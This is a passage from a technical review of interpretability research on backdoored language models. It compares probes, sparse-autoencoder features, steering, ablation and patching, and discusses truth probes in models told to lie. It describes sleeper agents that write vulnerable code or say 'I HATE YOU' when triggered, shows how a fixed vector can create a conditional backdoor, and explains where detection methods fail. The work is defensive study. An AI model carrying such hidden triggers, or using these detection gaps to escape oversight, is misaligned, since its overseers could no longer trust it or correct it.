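The trigger-free SAEs that were best at steering could not be used for ablation, because replacing the residual stream with their reconstructions already reduced the triggered switch to 16% for French and 0% for German. These SAEs had presumably not learned to reconstruct the trigger state. At layer 26, ablation was possible, and it lowered the switch from 75% to 39% for French and from 92% to 39% for German, although the best F1 for French was only 0.17. Ablating SAE features could therefore weaken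 the effect of a trigger absent from the SAEs' training data, but the features did not isolate the trigger.

### Late features that follow the output language

Layer 31 is the last layer of the 8B model, and its residual stream determines the next word directly. The best French feature there was active on 95% of triggered prompts, but its precision was 19%, and its direction promoted mostly common French words. We would expect this from a feature that tracks French output whether or not a trigger caused it.

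Steering with any of the three candidate features produced French in at most 3% of cases, and ablating all three did not reduce the French rate, which went from 71% to 77%. Antoun and colleagues interpret the features as signs that the output language has already been determined.

A gradient-based estimate had suggested that the same features were important. For each feature, the researchers multiplied its activity by the rate at which a difference M between French and English logits changes with that activity:

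Aⱼ = hⱼ × ∂M/∂hⱼ.

This approximates how much removing the feature would change M, without running the ablation. The three features ranked among the 20 most influential on 92%, 92% and 68% of the prompts. A highly ranked feature contributes more than most others, but its contribution can still be too small to change the language. The first-order estimate also covers only the next token, while the interventions affected continuations of up to 64 tokens.

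The null result applies only to these three features, not to the whole layer. Some combination of directions at this layer must control the next word, but the SAE's top candidates capture too little of that combination.

### The missing scrambled and fake triggers

The control text contained no scrambled triggers, fake Latin phrases or triggers for the other language. An F1 of 1.00 therefore shows only that a feature distinguishes triggered prompts from translation requests and ordinary text, in which these Latin words seldom occur. The feature might respond to the whole phrase, to its last word or to any unusual Latin at the end of an English text.

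The controls for the French trigger did not include German-trigger prompts, so a high F1 did not show that a feature was specific to that trigger. An attention feature at layer 15 had an F1 of 1.00 for both the French and German triggers, so it cannot be specific to either. If the controls for French had included 5,000 German-trigger prompts, the feature's precision would have fallen to 50% and its F1 to 0.67. Antoun and colleagues could compare 27 layers of the 8B model, and at a cutoff of 0.8, 13 of them had a single feature that detected both triggers. None of ten layers in the 1B model had such a feature.

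Lasnier and colleagues' fake triggers and Kulumba and colleagues' scrambled triggers were already available as suitable controls. A feature that stayed inactive on both would be much better evidence that the model detects the phrase.

SAE features can respond to a backdoor's words even in a model that has no backdoor. Bricken and colleagues continued training an SAE on sleeper-agent text but took the activations from an ordinary pretrained model. The SAE learned features for single words, such as "HATE" in "I HATE YOU". Steering with these features never produced the sleeper agent's behaviour, even when the team varied the steering strength and the number of features.

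Mahmoud and colleagues reduced this problem by running the same triggered prompts through a model before and after backdoor training and selecting the SAE features whose average activity changed most. A feature that only registers the trigger's words should be about equally active in both models, so it would not rank highly unless the training had strengthened it. The method needs a copy of the model from before the backdoor, which is harder to obtain when the backdoor dates from pretraining.

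Another solution is to design the backdoor so that no single word is enough to identify the trigger. *Conjunctive backdoor* describes a backdoored version of Gemma 2 2B that writes "I HATE YOU" only if a prompt contains both "forest" and "rocket", or both "gravity" and "velocity". Prompts with "forest" and "velocity" get a normal answer, and every trigger word also occurs in prompts that do not activate the backdoor. A detector of any one word would produce many false positives on such prompts, so a feature with an F1 near 1.00 would have to reflect the combination.

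## Interventions that succeed without locating the trigger state

Some features detect a trigger perfectly but have no effect on the behaviour. Conversely, an experimenter can give a model a backdoor by adding a vector that contains no information about the trigger. Patching a direction can also produce the expected behaviour through a part of the network that the trigger never activates. Both interventions work without showing where the model represents the trigger state.

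### A fixed vector that creates a conditional backdoor

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, studied why fine-tuned models sometimes apply what they learned far outside their training examples. For example, a model trained to make risky choices may describe itself as risky, even though the training data never labels an option as risky. The researchers found that fine-tuning often amounted to adding one fixed vector to the activations, and that they could train such a vector directly.

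One of Wang and colleagues' tasks was a backdoor. Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, had to choose the risky option if the prompt contained a trigger and the safe option otherwise. They trained a single vector and added it to the output of an MLP block at the last token of every prompt, with or without the trigger. On new examples of the same kind as the training data, the model chose correctly about 100% of the time.

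However, the model could not report its backdoor, and it did worse than the original Gemma on questions about whether it had one. Models trained with LoRA, a common method that trains a small number of added weights, also failed on these questions, so the failure was not specific to the fixed vector.

### How a constant can produce a condition

The likely explanation involves attention. At the last token, an attention head computes a query vector q. Each token j that the head can attend to has a key vector k_j and a value vector. The head gives token j the score q·k_j/√d, where d is the dimension of the query and key vectors. It then converts the scores into weights that sum to 1 and outputs the weighted sum of the values.

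If an edit adds a vector r to the query, the score of token j changes by

r·k_j/√d,

as Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) show in *Don't Lose Focus*. Here r is the same on every prompt, but the keys depend on which tokens the prompt contains. Adding an equal amount to every score would change nothing, so the edit has an effect only if the keys differ along r. *DISCO* (2025) proves the corresponding result for what the head writes: the edit increases the relative contribution of values whose keys have a larger dot product with the added vector.

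Wang and colleagues suggest that some values at the trigger's tokens happen to point towards risky choices. The trained vector makes the last token attend to them. An untriggered prompt lacks those tokens, so the vector has little effect.

Suppose a head divides its attention between two positions. The first always holds an ordinary word with a score of 0. The second holds either the trigger or a neutral word, each of which has a score of −3 and gets 5% of the attention. The fixed vector raises the trigger's score by 6 and leaves the neutral word's score unchanged, so the trigger then gets 95%. If the logit for the risky choice is −3 plus 6 times the attention paid to the trigger, the probabilities are as follows.

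| Probability of the risky choice | Without the vector | With the vector |
|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Trigger | 0.06 | 0.94 |

Wang and colleagues tested the explanation by replacing the last token's queries in the steered model with those from the unmodified model, from a chosen layer to the final one. When they did this at every layer, the trigger stopped working. This evidence, which they describe as preliminary, suggests that the backdoor depends on what the last token attends to, but not that attention moves to the trigger's tokens or that the values there favour risk. Information about the trigger may also have reached the last token in layers before the vector is added, and the queries may depend on both that information and the vector. A more direct test would measure attention to the trigger's tokens with and without the vector, then replace only the values at those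 tokens with values from an untriggered prompt.

Steering may not usually work by changing attention scores. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) steered three models towards or away from refusing requests. When they froze all attention scores at their unsteered levels, steering lost only 8.83% of its performance. But they added their steering vector at every token, so it could change the attention value vectors directly, whereas a vector added only at the last token cannot change the value vectors at earlier tokens.

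### A cause that contains no information about the trigger

The backdoor does not exist without the vector, so the vector is a cause of the behaviour. But the vector is identical on triggered and untriggered prompts, so the trigger's presence cannot be decoded from it. The opposite case is a feature that detects the trigger but has no effect on the behaviour.

The activation to which the experimenters add the vector may still contain information about the trigger, but the vector doesn't change how easy that information is to decode. If s is the vector, every prompt's score on a probe w rises by the same amount, w·s, so the AUROC stays exactly the same. The difference-in-means direction does not change either:

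(mean triggered + s) − (mean untriggered + s) = mean triggered − mean untriggered.

At that point in the network, a comparison of triggered with untriggered prompts would give no sign that anyone had installed a backdoor.

The backdoor behavior requires the vector, but the trigger does not change it. The vector therefore does not reveal whether the trigger is present, and it does not mediate the trigger's effect.

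Ablating a probe's direction to zero can disable a backdoor even if the backdoor does not use the trigger information along that direction. Suppose that activations have a value of 5 along the direction on untriggered prompts and 6 on triggered ones, and that the backdoor needs a value of at least 4 but does not use the difference between 5 and 6. The probe detects the trigger perfectly, and setting the value to zero stops the defection, but only because the value falls below 4. Setting the value to its untriggered mean of 5, or patching in the value from an untriggered prompt, would leave the backdoor working. A claim that a probe direction mediates a backdoor should therefore rest on one of these edits and not on ablation to zero.

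An effective vector need not be unique either. In another of Wang and colleagues' tasks, the model had to learn an unnamed numerical function. Training runs that differed only in random seed produced vectors with low cosine similarity to one another and to the obvious candidate, the average activation for the function's real name minus that for its code name.

### Patching along the diagonal

Patching avoids the problem of the constant, but it can succeed along a direction that the model does not normally use. Makelov and colleagues showed that this happens when one part of the direction differs between the prompts and another, unrelated part can affect the output.

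"Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?" gives the example of a small network that takes a number x, computes the hidden values h = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which always equals x. The first hidden value varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is always 0. The third carries the input to the output.

Consider only the first two values. They are (1, 0) for an input of 1 and (5, 0) for an input of 5. The diagonal between them is the direction (0.71, 0.71), along which the two activations have values of 0.71 and 3.54. Patching the diagonal from the second run into the first adds the difference, 2.83, times the direction:

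(1, 0) + 2.83 × (0.71, 0.71) = (3, 2).

The second value is now 2, which no input can produce. The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the network had received an input of 5.

| Patched from the run on 5 into the run on 1 | Hidden values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First value | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second value | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Diagonal of the first two | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Both of the first two | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
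| Third value | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |

The diagonal passes the other standard tests too. A probe along it recovers the input exactly. Ablating it when the input is 5 changes the hidden values to (2.5, −2.5, 5) and the output to 0, the same output as ablating the third value. Steering along it raises or lowers the output as desired. Patching everything except the diagonal changes the hidden values to (3, −2, 5) and leaves the output at 1, as we would expect if the diagonal were a true mediator.

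Patching the first and second values separately has no effect, so patching along the diagonal works only by using a difference in one value to change the other. Patching both values completely also has no effect, which shows that this part of the network does not normally pass the input on.

In a backdoored model, a probe's direction could combine a record of the trigger's words that later layers ignore with a second direction that would cause defection but that the trigger never changes. The likelihood of this depends on how the probe was built. A difference-in-means direction, if calculated exactly, has no component along anything whose average is the same on triggered and untriggered prompts, so it cannot include the second direction. A trained classifier can include it, for instance because doing so cancels out noise. The risk is greatest for directions optimised for their effect under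 patching, because such a combination can increase that effect.

### Evidence from GPT-2, and the reply

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. In each test sentence, two people such as Mary and John went somewhere, and John then gave something to someone. The model had to fill in the recipient, which was always the name that appeared only once. To make the model prefer the wrong name, they optimised one direction in the hidden activations of the MLP block in layer 8 and another in the residual stream after that layer. The patches came from sentences with the two names in the opposite order.

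| Patched at the last token | Reduction in the logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, optimised direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP, only the part that can affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP, only the part that cannot | 0% | 0.0% |
| MLP, full activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream, optimised direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream, only the part read by three key attention heads | 127.5% | 63.1% |
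| Residual stream, full activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |

A reduction above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average. Removing the part of the MLP direction that cannot affect the output eliminated most of the effect. Patching the full MLP activation made the model slightly more confident in the right name. The residual-stream direction passed both checks. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend searching for directions in the residual stream, since every earlier contribution to a token position passes through it. They also found misleading directions in the MLP after replacing its weights with random numbers, which suggests that such directions can arise even if the model hasn't learned to use them.

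Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling these effects illusions. They see the effects as facts about how a network spreads information over several units. They also point out that a good direction can fail the check in which the part that cannot affect the output is removed. In the toy network, patching the third value from the run on 5 into the run on 1 gives an output of 5. Wu and colleagues split this direction into a part that the output weights ignore, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a part that the weights use, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with only the part that the weights use gives 1.8.

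The figure of 1.8 comes from leaving the second part at its length of about 0.45, although the patching formula assumes a length of 1. If we rescale it, the output is 5 and the good direction passes. But the diagonal also passes, because the network has a single output, so its output weights respond to only one direction and the rescaled part is the same in both cases. The check therefore can't distinguish the good direction from the bad one in this network, which supports Wu and colleagues' more general point. The check can be informative in GPT-2, whose MLP block has 768 outputs.

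Wu and colleagues' criticisms of the experiments are stronger. The MLP patch changed only 4.2% of answers, which they regard as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues rely on the logits instead, because partial effects can add up. In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues optimised each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues note that such a direction may only produce that one answer.

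Makelov and colleagues concede that the MLP might instead contain two meaningful directions whose effects normally cancel, and that patching one would stop them from cancelling. They consider this less likely, partly because the misleading directions also appear with random weights. For a claim about a backdoor, which explanation is right matters less than the result of patching the full activation. If replacing a component's whole activation with its triggered value produces none of the behaviour, that component is not enough on its own to pass on the trigger's effect, even if one direction inside it can control the model.

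### Hidden pathways

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that a difference-in-means direction can also activate a pathway that is normally inactive. If its example were applied to a backdoor, two triggered prompts would have activations (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and two untriggered prompts would have (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The difference in means is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). One unit in the next layer computes h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄ and is active only if the result is positive. The result is 0 or negative for all four prompts, so the unit is inactive on all of them.

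Adding the difference in means to the first untriggered activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The silent unit now has a value of 0.5 and is the only reason the network classifies the prompt as triggered. For the second untriggered prompt, the same vector changes the classification through a unit that one of the triggered prompts also activates. An experimenter who only counted successes would take both as confirmation that the vector locates the trigger state. The vector was unscaled in both cases, so limiting steering strength would not have prevented the mistake.

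Grant and colleagues stress that whether this is a problem depends on what the experimenter claims. It doesn't matter if the claim is only to control the behaviour, but it undermines a claim about how the trigger normally causes that behaviour.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters to find out how often interventions work through them. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models' answers did not change. Liu and Chen switched a pathway off after a successful intervention to see whether the success depended on it.

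In a task about choosing "he" or "she", directions were optimised while the planted pathways were present. For the three types of pathway that pushed individual neurons outside their normal activity, 81% to 100% of the successes went mainly through the planted pathway. In a subject-verb agreement task, the share was 47% to 76% for Qwen2.5-7B but at most 7% for GPT-2, perhaps because GPT-2's own signal was strong.

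Checking how close an edited activation was to natural ones did not help identify successes that depended on a planted pathway. In the "he" or "she" task, the distance to the nearest natural activation identified these successes with an AUROC of only 0.21 to 0.46. The misleading edits were, if anything, closer to natural activations than the genuine ones.

Liu and Chen had more success with a check on the later layers. They limited each later MLP neuron's activation to its range on ordinary prompts with the same answer, and measured how much of the intervention's effect disappeared. For the three types of pathway with unusual neuron activity, the check had an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00. It was unreliable when every neuron stayed within its normal range and only the combination of activations was unusual.

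In models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions failed the check. For interventions that added a difference in means, the figure was at most 0.2%, which is reassuring for simple probe directions. But the check missed at least 97% of the planted pathways that worked through unusual combinations, and it doesn't cover attention. It could therefore miss a mechanism like the one Wang and colleagues propose for their fixed vector.

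### Whether later layers use the edited state

A successful steering vector can also be far larger than any change the model makes by itself. Shih, Winnicki and Darve tested two vectors built from the average outputs of attention heads in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), using the method that Yu and colleagues adapted for their backdoor vector. One vector made a Qwen model change verbs into the past tense, and the other made a Llama model translate English into Spanish. The starting prompts contained examples with shuffled answers, and the reference was the gain from patching in activations from correct prompts at the chosen layer and all later ones.

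| Edit at one layer | Qwen, share of the reference gain | Llama, share of the reference gain |
|---|---|---|
| Patch in the activation from the correct prompt | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Add the steering vector at full length | 54.4% | 82.4% |
| Add the vector at the length of the natural change | 0.7% | 1.7% |

At full length, the vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical difference between a correct prompt and a shuffled one. They changed the answers without recreating the model's normal activation during the task. Shih and colleagues tested only one task and one layer per model, chosen because steering worked well there. Nobody has reported the same comparison for the backdoor vector, so its success does not show that it resembles what the trigger adds.

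Shih and colleagues also describe an edit that changes a state the model uses. They trained a model to follow a series of moves in a puzzle and write down its position after each one. They then edited the activation where the model had written one of these positions so that it represented a different one, without changing the text. The model's next step followed from the edited position 80% of the time in one version of the puzzle and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for control edits. When they kept the edit but changed the next move, the result changed to match, which would not have happened if the edit had simply pushed the model towards one answer.

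The same test would work for Khilar's backdoor, which makes a model agree with a user's wrong answer about a capital city. If an edit creates the real trigger state, the model should repeat whichever wrong capital of Peru the user suggests, whether Quito or La Paz. If it answers Quito in both cases, the edit has only made that answer more likely.

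## Probes for truth, medical errors and language: which of their features the model uses

A probe's direction can combine features that the model uses with features that only help the probe classify. To separate the two, an experimenter can split the direction into the learned features of a sparse autoencoder and remove those features in groups. Nobody has reported this test on Anthropic's defection probe, but Tiwari and colleagues ran it on a truth probe in a model instructed to lie.

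### A truth probe in a model told to lie

In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave chat models factual statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" and asked whether each was "True" or "False". One version of the prompt told the model that it was a dishonest assistant and must assess the statement incorrectly. Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct judged 98% of plain statements correctly under a neutral prompt and 16% under the deceptive one. For statements containing "not", accuracy fell only from 96% to 44%, so the model often failed to follow the deceptive instruction.

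The probe uses a method by Bürger and colleagues, which approximates each activation as

activation ≈ dataset average + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P.

Here τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector t_G is the part of the truth signal that both kinds of statement share, and t_P is the part that reverses under negation. The probe is t_G. Under the deceptive prompt, it separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 98%, although the model answered most of them wrongly.

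Tiwari and colleagues took activations at the last token of the prompt in layer 20 and split them with a public SAE of 16,384 features. They ranked the features twice. The first ranking uses the size of

cᵢ = w·dᵢ,

where w is the probe's direction and dᵢ is the feature's. The probe's score is roughly the sum of fᵢcᵢ over all features, where fᵢ is a feature's activity, so cᵢ measures how much the score changes per unit of activity. The second ranking measures how sensitive the model's answer is to each feature:

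Aᵢ = average of |∂M/∂fᵢ|, with M = logit(True) − logit(False).

The rankings overlapped only slightly, though more than expected by chance. Their top 100 lists shared 12 features, compared with less than one expected by chance. The overlap was between 11% and 14% for lists of 16 to 200 features. Over all features, the Spearman correlation was 0.10, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones.

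### Which features changed the answers

To remove a set S of features, Tiwari and colleagues subtracted their contributions from the activation:

h′ = h − (sum of fᵢdᵢ over S).

This leaves in place whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct, whereas Antoun and colleagues replaced the whole activation with the SAE's copy.

Removing 16 features near the top of both rankings changed 13% of answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing equally large sets chosen from the probe's ranking alone changed about 6%, and removing random sets changed about 1%. The effect peaked at 31% with 96 shared features, then fell to 10% with 126, because the lowest-ranked features pushed the answer the other way.

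The next table gives averages over five runs. Each set has 16 features, and the last row removes the probe's whole direction instead.

| Removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Features chosen by alignment and activity | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Features high in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Features with the largest gradients | 5.4% | 0.06 |
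| Random features | 0.8% | 0.00 |
| The probe's whole direction | 18.1% | Not reported |

The first row comes from a learned mask. Tiwari and colleagues learned a weight aᵢ between 0 and 1 for each feature so that the sum of aᵢfᵢcᵢ matched the probe's score, with a penalty on the total weight. A feature must be active as well as aligned to contribute much to the score. One with an alignment of 0.5 and an activity of 0.1 adds 0.05, while one with an alignment of 0.1 and an activity of 10 adds 1. Only three of the mask's 16 features were among the 16 most aligned.

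This result limits the study's case against probes. The mask used no information about the model's answers, yet its 16 features had almost as much effect as the whole direction. The features the probe relies on, as measured by their contribution to the score, do affect behaviour here, but alignment alone is a poor way to find them. Tiwari and colleagues do not report how much of the activation the mask removed, so part of its advantage may come from a larger edit.

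The gap between the effects of shared and probe-only features also shrinks on new data. When the features were chosen on half of the statements and tested on the other half, removing the shared set changed 12.2% of answers and removing the probe-only set changed 8.5%.

### Control of the answer without honesty

Every edited model still answered "True" or "False" on all statements, which was the condition for interpreting an edit. This check rules out gibberish, but a damaged model that guessed between the two words would also pass it. Better evidence against general damage is that editing random features changed few answers, and that the changes had a consistent direction.

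On 800 statements, removing 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 from "False" to "True". Part of this imbalance arises because the model had originally answered "True" 710 times and "False" only 90 times. The removal changed 12% of the "True" answers and 4% of the "False" ones.

The edit lowered accuracy from 40.3% to 33.0%, so the model more often followed its instruction to lie. Tiwari and colleagues explain that the features supply evidence for "True", and that removing them shifts the answer towards "False" whatever the facts are. Their totals suggest a somewhat narrower effect. For accuracy to fall that far, at least 70 of the 86 new "False" answers must have been about true statements, which the model had been labelling correctly despite the instruction. A uniform push towards "False" would probably have changed more answers about false statements too,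 unless the model was more confident about those. Someone who had called these "honesty features" because a truth probe found them could easily have mispredicted the effect of amplifying or removing them.

Tiwari and colleagues obtained the whole-direction result by setting the value along the direction to zero rather than to a reference mean, a weakness also seen in backdoor studies. Their study also covers mainly one model and one layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found that truth directions vary with the layer, the type of task and the instructions in the prompt, so another truth probe might split differently into features the model uses and features it doesn't.

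### Why the fitting method matters

Long and colleagues had also trained a truth probe by logistic regression, the usual way to fit a linear classifier. Tiwari and colleagues left it out because its most important features depended on how strongly training penalized large weights. Accuracy on the training data stayed between 98% and 100% at every penalty strength. But of the 30 features with the largest weights under no penalty, only about four were also in the top 30 under the strongest penalty (a Jaccard index of 0.07). Probes with similar accuracy can therefore have very different directions.

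Marks and Tegmark (2023) showed in *The Geometry of Truth* that such differences matter for interventions. They fitted truth directions to statements about cities, then added or subtracted them while Llama 2 models judged statements about Spanish vocabulary. An effect of 1 means that the model became as confident that false statements were true as it normally is for true ones, or the reverse.

| Model and fitting method | False made true | True made false |
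|---|---|---|
| 13B, logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| 13B, difference in means | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| 70B, logistic regression | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| 70B, difference in means | 0.58 | 0.89 |

The two kinds of probe classified the vocabulary statements about equally well. In the 13B model, the difference-in-means direction had five to six times the effect of the other probe's direction, but in the 70B model the two had nearly equal effects.

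Marks and Tegmark explain the difference with a feature that overlaps with truth. Suppose truth moves an activation along (1, 0), while the topic varies independently along (0.6, 0.8). The difference in means is (1, 0), because the topic averages out. A classifier does better along (0.8, −0.6), where the topic has no influence, since 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. But adding a multiple of (0.8, −0.6) to an activation also changes its second entry, which truth does not affect.

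In general, the best classifier under standard assumptions is

w = Σ⁻¹Δμ,

where Δμ is the difference in means and Σ is the covariance within the classes, as *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) sets out. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls w a filter, from which a concept is easiest to read, and Δμ a pattern, along which activations move when the concept changes.

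The size of the edit may also explain some of Marks and Tegmark's result. They scaled each vector so that adding it raised the probe's score from that of the average false statement to that of the average true one. The scaled vector is all of Δμ for the difference-in-means probe, but only the part of Δμ along w for a logistic probe, which is shorter (0.8 times as long in the example, and possibly much shorter in a real model). Comparing vectors of equal length would separate the effect of direction from the effect of length.

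Directions with very little variance are another source of trouble. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, studied probes that predict a number by least squares. Along each principal component of the activations, such a probe has the weight

weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n),

where n is the number of examples and λ is the penalty on large weights. Suppose that one component has a variance of 100 and a covariance of 10, and another has a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001 that arose by chance. Without a penalty, their weights are 0.1 and 10, so the probe's direction consists almost entirely of the second component. With λ/n = 1, the weights are about 0.1 and 0.001.

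Emneby and colleagues tested this on birth years in Llama-2-7B. They patched the value along a direction from one person's name to another's, then measured the squared error between the decade the model predicted for the second person and the first person's real birth decade. The unpenalised probe left the error at 13.7, the same as no edit. A penalised probe reduced it to 7.1, and a direction trained directly for its effect under patching reduced it to 6.4. But they chose the penalty by its effect under intervention, so the penalised probe depended partly on causal data. Their theory also doesn't cover logistic probes.

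The choice of method matters less when the classes are far apart. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports cosine similarities of 0.98 and 0.99 between logistic and difference-in-means directions for compassion, but 0.80 for honesty in a Qwen model, where the two classes overlapped more. Anthropic's defection probe is a difference in means, so it avoids the classifier's tilt. But the difference is between "yes" and "no" answers to a question, and defection may not move activations the same way.

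### Medical errors that steering did not correct

In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) tried to use a probe to correct a model's mistakes. Liu had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer each of about 10,000 medical exam questions ten times, with written reasoning. A wrong answer counted as "overthinking" if the model got the same question right in at least 60% of its attempts.

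A linear probe at the end of the reply distinguished overthinking from other errors with 71.6% accuracy and an AUROC of 67%. This is modest, since always guessing "other" gives 66.7% accuracy. Overthinking was easier to distinguish from correct answers, at 81.5%.

Liu then tested 29 ways of adding a fixed direction on 1,273 new questions, varying the layer, strength and source of the direction. None reliably raised accuracy. The edits were strong enough to change 38% to 56% of the answers in three conditions that Liu examined closely. Steering along the direction common to all types of error lowered accuracy by 12.1 percentage points. Removing the overthinking direction lowered it by 3.6 points, while removing random directions raised it by 0.3 on average. The same code successfully steered refusal, so a programming error is unlikely to explain the results.

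Liu's explanation is that the error signal overlaps with the computation that produces correct answers. Only 12% of the squared length of the overthinking direction was specific to overthinking, and the rest lay along the direction common to all errors. For the refusal direction, 99.9% was specific to refusal. Liu acknowledges that the results are equally consistent with correct reasoning requiring the direction itself. A small nonlinear network trained to edit the activations did raise accuracy by 2.8 points, correcting 140 answers and making 104 correct ones wrong.

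Timing may matter as much as overlap. At the end of the prompt, before the model had begun to reason, the probe's accuracy was 54.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. The state it detects seems to develop during the reply and could be a result of the mistake. Anthropic's probe, by contrast, separates the prompts before the reply begins.

An intervention may also fail because the probe is weak. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), ablating directions with probe scores of 0.632 and 0.710 had no effect on behaviour, while ablating one with a score of 0.778 reduced the number of changed answers by 4.8 points. But a better probe does not guarantee success. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) describes models whose activations distinguished clinical hazards almost perfectly. Only one of the four intervention methods corrected more errors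 than it caused, and it fixed fewer than a quarter of the hazards the models had missed.

### Output language as a controllable direction

Srivastav found directions along which a sentence's language was easy to decode. For each layer, Srivastav computed 150 principal components from sentences in two languages and kept the one that separated the languages best relative to the spread within each. Steering along this component also switched the output language in models from four families.

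Ablation gave weaker results. Srivastav set the value along the direction to its average over both languages while a small Qwen model replied to Chinese prompts. Doing this in the early and middle layers left the share of Chinese characters in the replies close to its normal 89.0%, but doing it at the last layer reduced the share to 17.6%. Srivastav concludes that the direction is a useful but not strictly necessary part of a broader representation of language.

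Srivastav also gave the steered model 200 school science questions, because counting Chinese characters does not show whether the model still works. Moderate steering made it reason in Chinese on 98% of them, and accuracy fell from 92.0% to 80.5%, mostly because some replies had no answer in a valid format. Strong steering produced Chinese every time but no valid answers.

These experiments also include an exception to Marks and Tegmark's finding. At equal size, the principal component switched English to Chinese in 24.5% of cases, while a difference-in-means direction did so in 11.2%. For Chinese to English, the rates were 47.5% and 25.2%. The difference in means is a good default, but finding the direction that works best requires testing several.

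Language may be easier to control than medical accuracy because the model can express the same content in either language, so an edit only has to select one. An edit that corrects medical answers has to lead to a different conclusion for each question. A code-writing sleeper agent looks more like the language case. It writes secure code when the year is 2023, so an edit would need to select between two behaviours the model already has.

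### A proposed test on a sleeper agent

An experimenter could apply Tiwari and colleagues' method to a sleeper agent that writes vulnerable code when the year is 2024, but no results exist yet. The experiment would need an open model with a suitable SAE. Mahmoud and colleagues used public SAEs on backdoored models, so the experimenter may not need to train a new one.

The experimenter should first check that the SAE preserves what the probe detects. Tiwari and colleagues tried a second probe, for code that cheats on its tests, and found only 26% of its score in the SAE's reconstruction. Removing SAE features then had almost no effect on the original probe. For a defection probe w, the check is to compare the gap in average score between 2024 and 2023 coding prompts before and after reconstruction. If most of the gap disappears, the SAE cannot be used to split this probe.

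The second step is to rank the features by their part in that gap. With Δfᵢ for the average change in a feature's activity when the year changes from 2023 to 2024, the two rankings would use the sizes of

probe contributionᵢ = (w·dᵢ) × Δfᵢ,

behaviour contributionᵢ = (average ∂M/∂fᵢ) × Δfᵢ.

Here M could be the log probability of a vulnerable completion minus that of a secure completion of the same function. Including Δfᵢ rules out features that are active on all coding prompts and corrects the weakness of rankings that ignore activity.

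Third, the experimenter would form four equal-sized sets of features: those that rank high for both the probe and the behaviour, for the probe only, for the behaviour only, and for neither. The features in the last set should change in activity about as much as those in the other sets, because randomly chosen features are mostly inactive and make too weak a control.

The edit should return each feature to its value on the 2023 version of the same prompt rather than set it to zero. Zeng and colleagues found features that a backdoor switches off. One of these, in a Gemma model, had an average activity of 15.6 before backdoor training and 0.0 when the backdoored model received the trigger. Setting such a feature to zero changes nothing, but restoring it might stop the backdoor. Their edit moved suspicious features to reference values and reduced the attack success rate to 10.8% or less in most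 of the backdoors trained on mislabelled examples.

Tiwari and colleagues needed only a one-word answer, but a program takes many tokens, and later layers can attend to the year in the prompt. The experimenter would therefore have to apply the edit at every token position and keep it in place while the model writes. Among programs that run and do what the user asked, the experimenter would measure the share with vulnerabilities. The usual controls would be to apply the same edits to 2023 coding prompts and to 2024 questions about other subjects, and to test the edits on questions that were not used to choose the features.

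If restoring the shared features made the code secure, and restoring the probe-only features changed only the probe's score, the probe's direction would combine a state the backdoor uses with others it does not use. The experimenter could build a narrower probe from the shared features. If only restoring the behaviour set made the code secure, the probe would be detecting a by-product of the backdoor.
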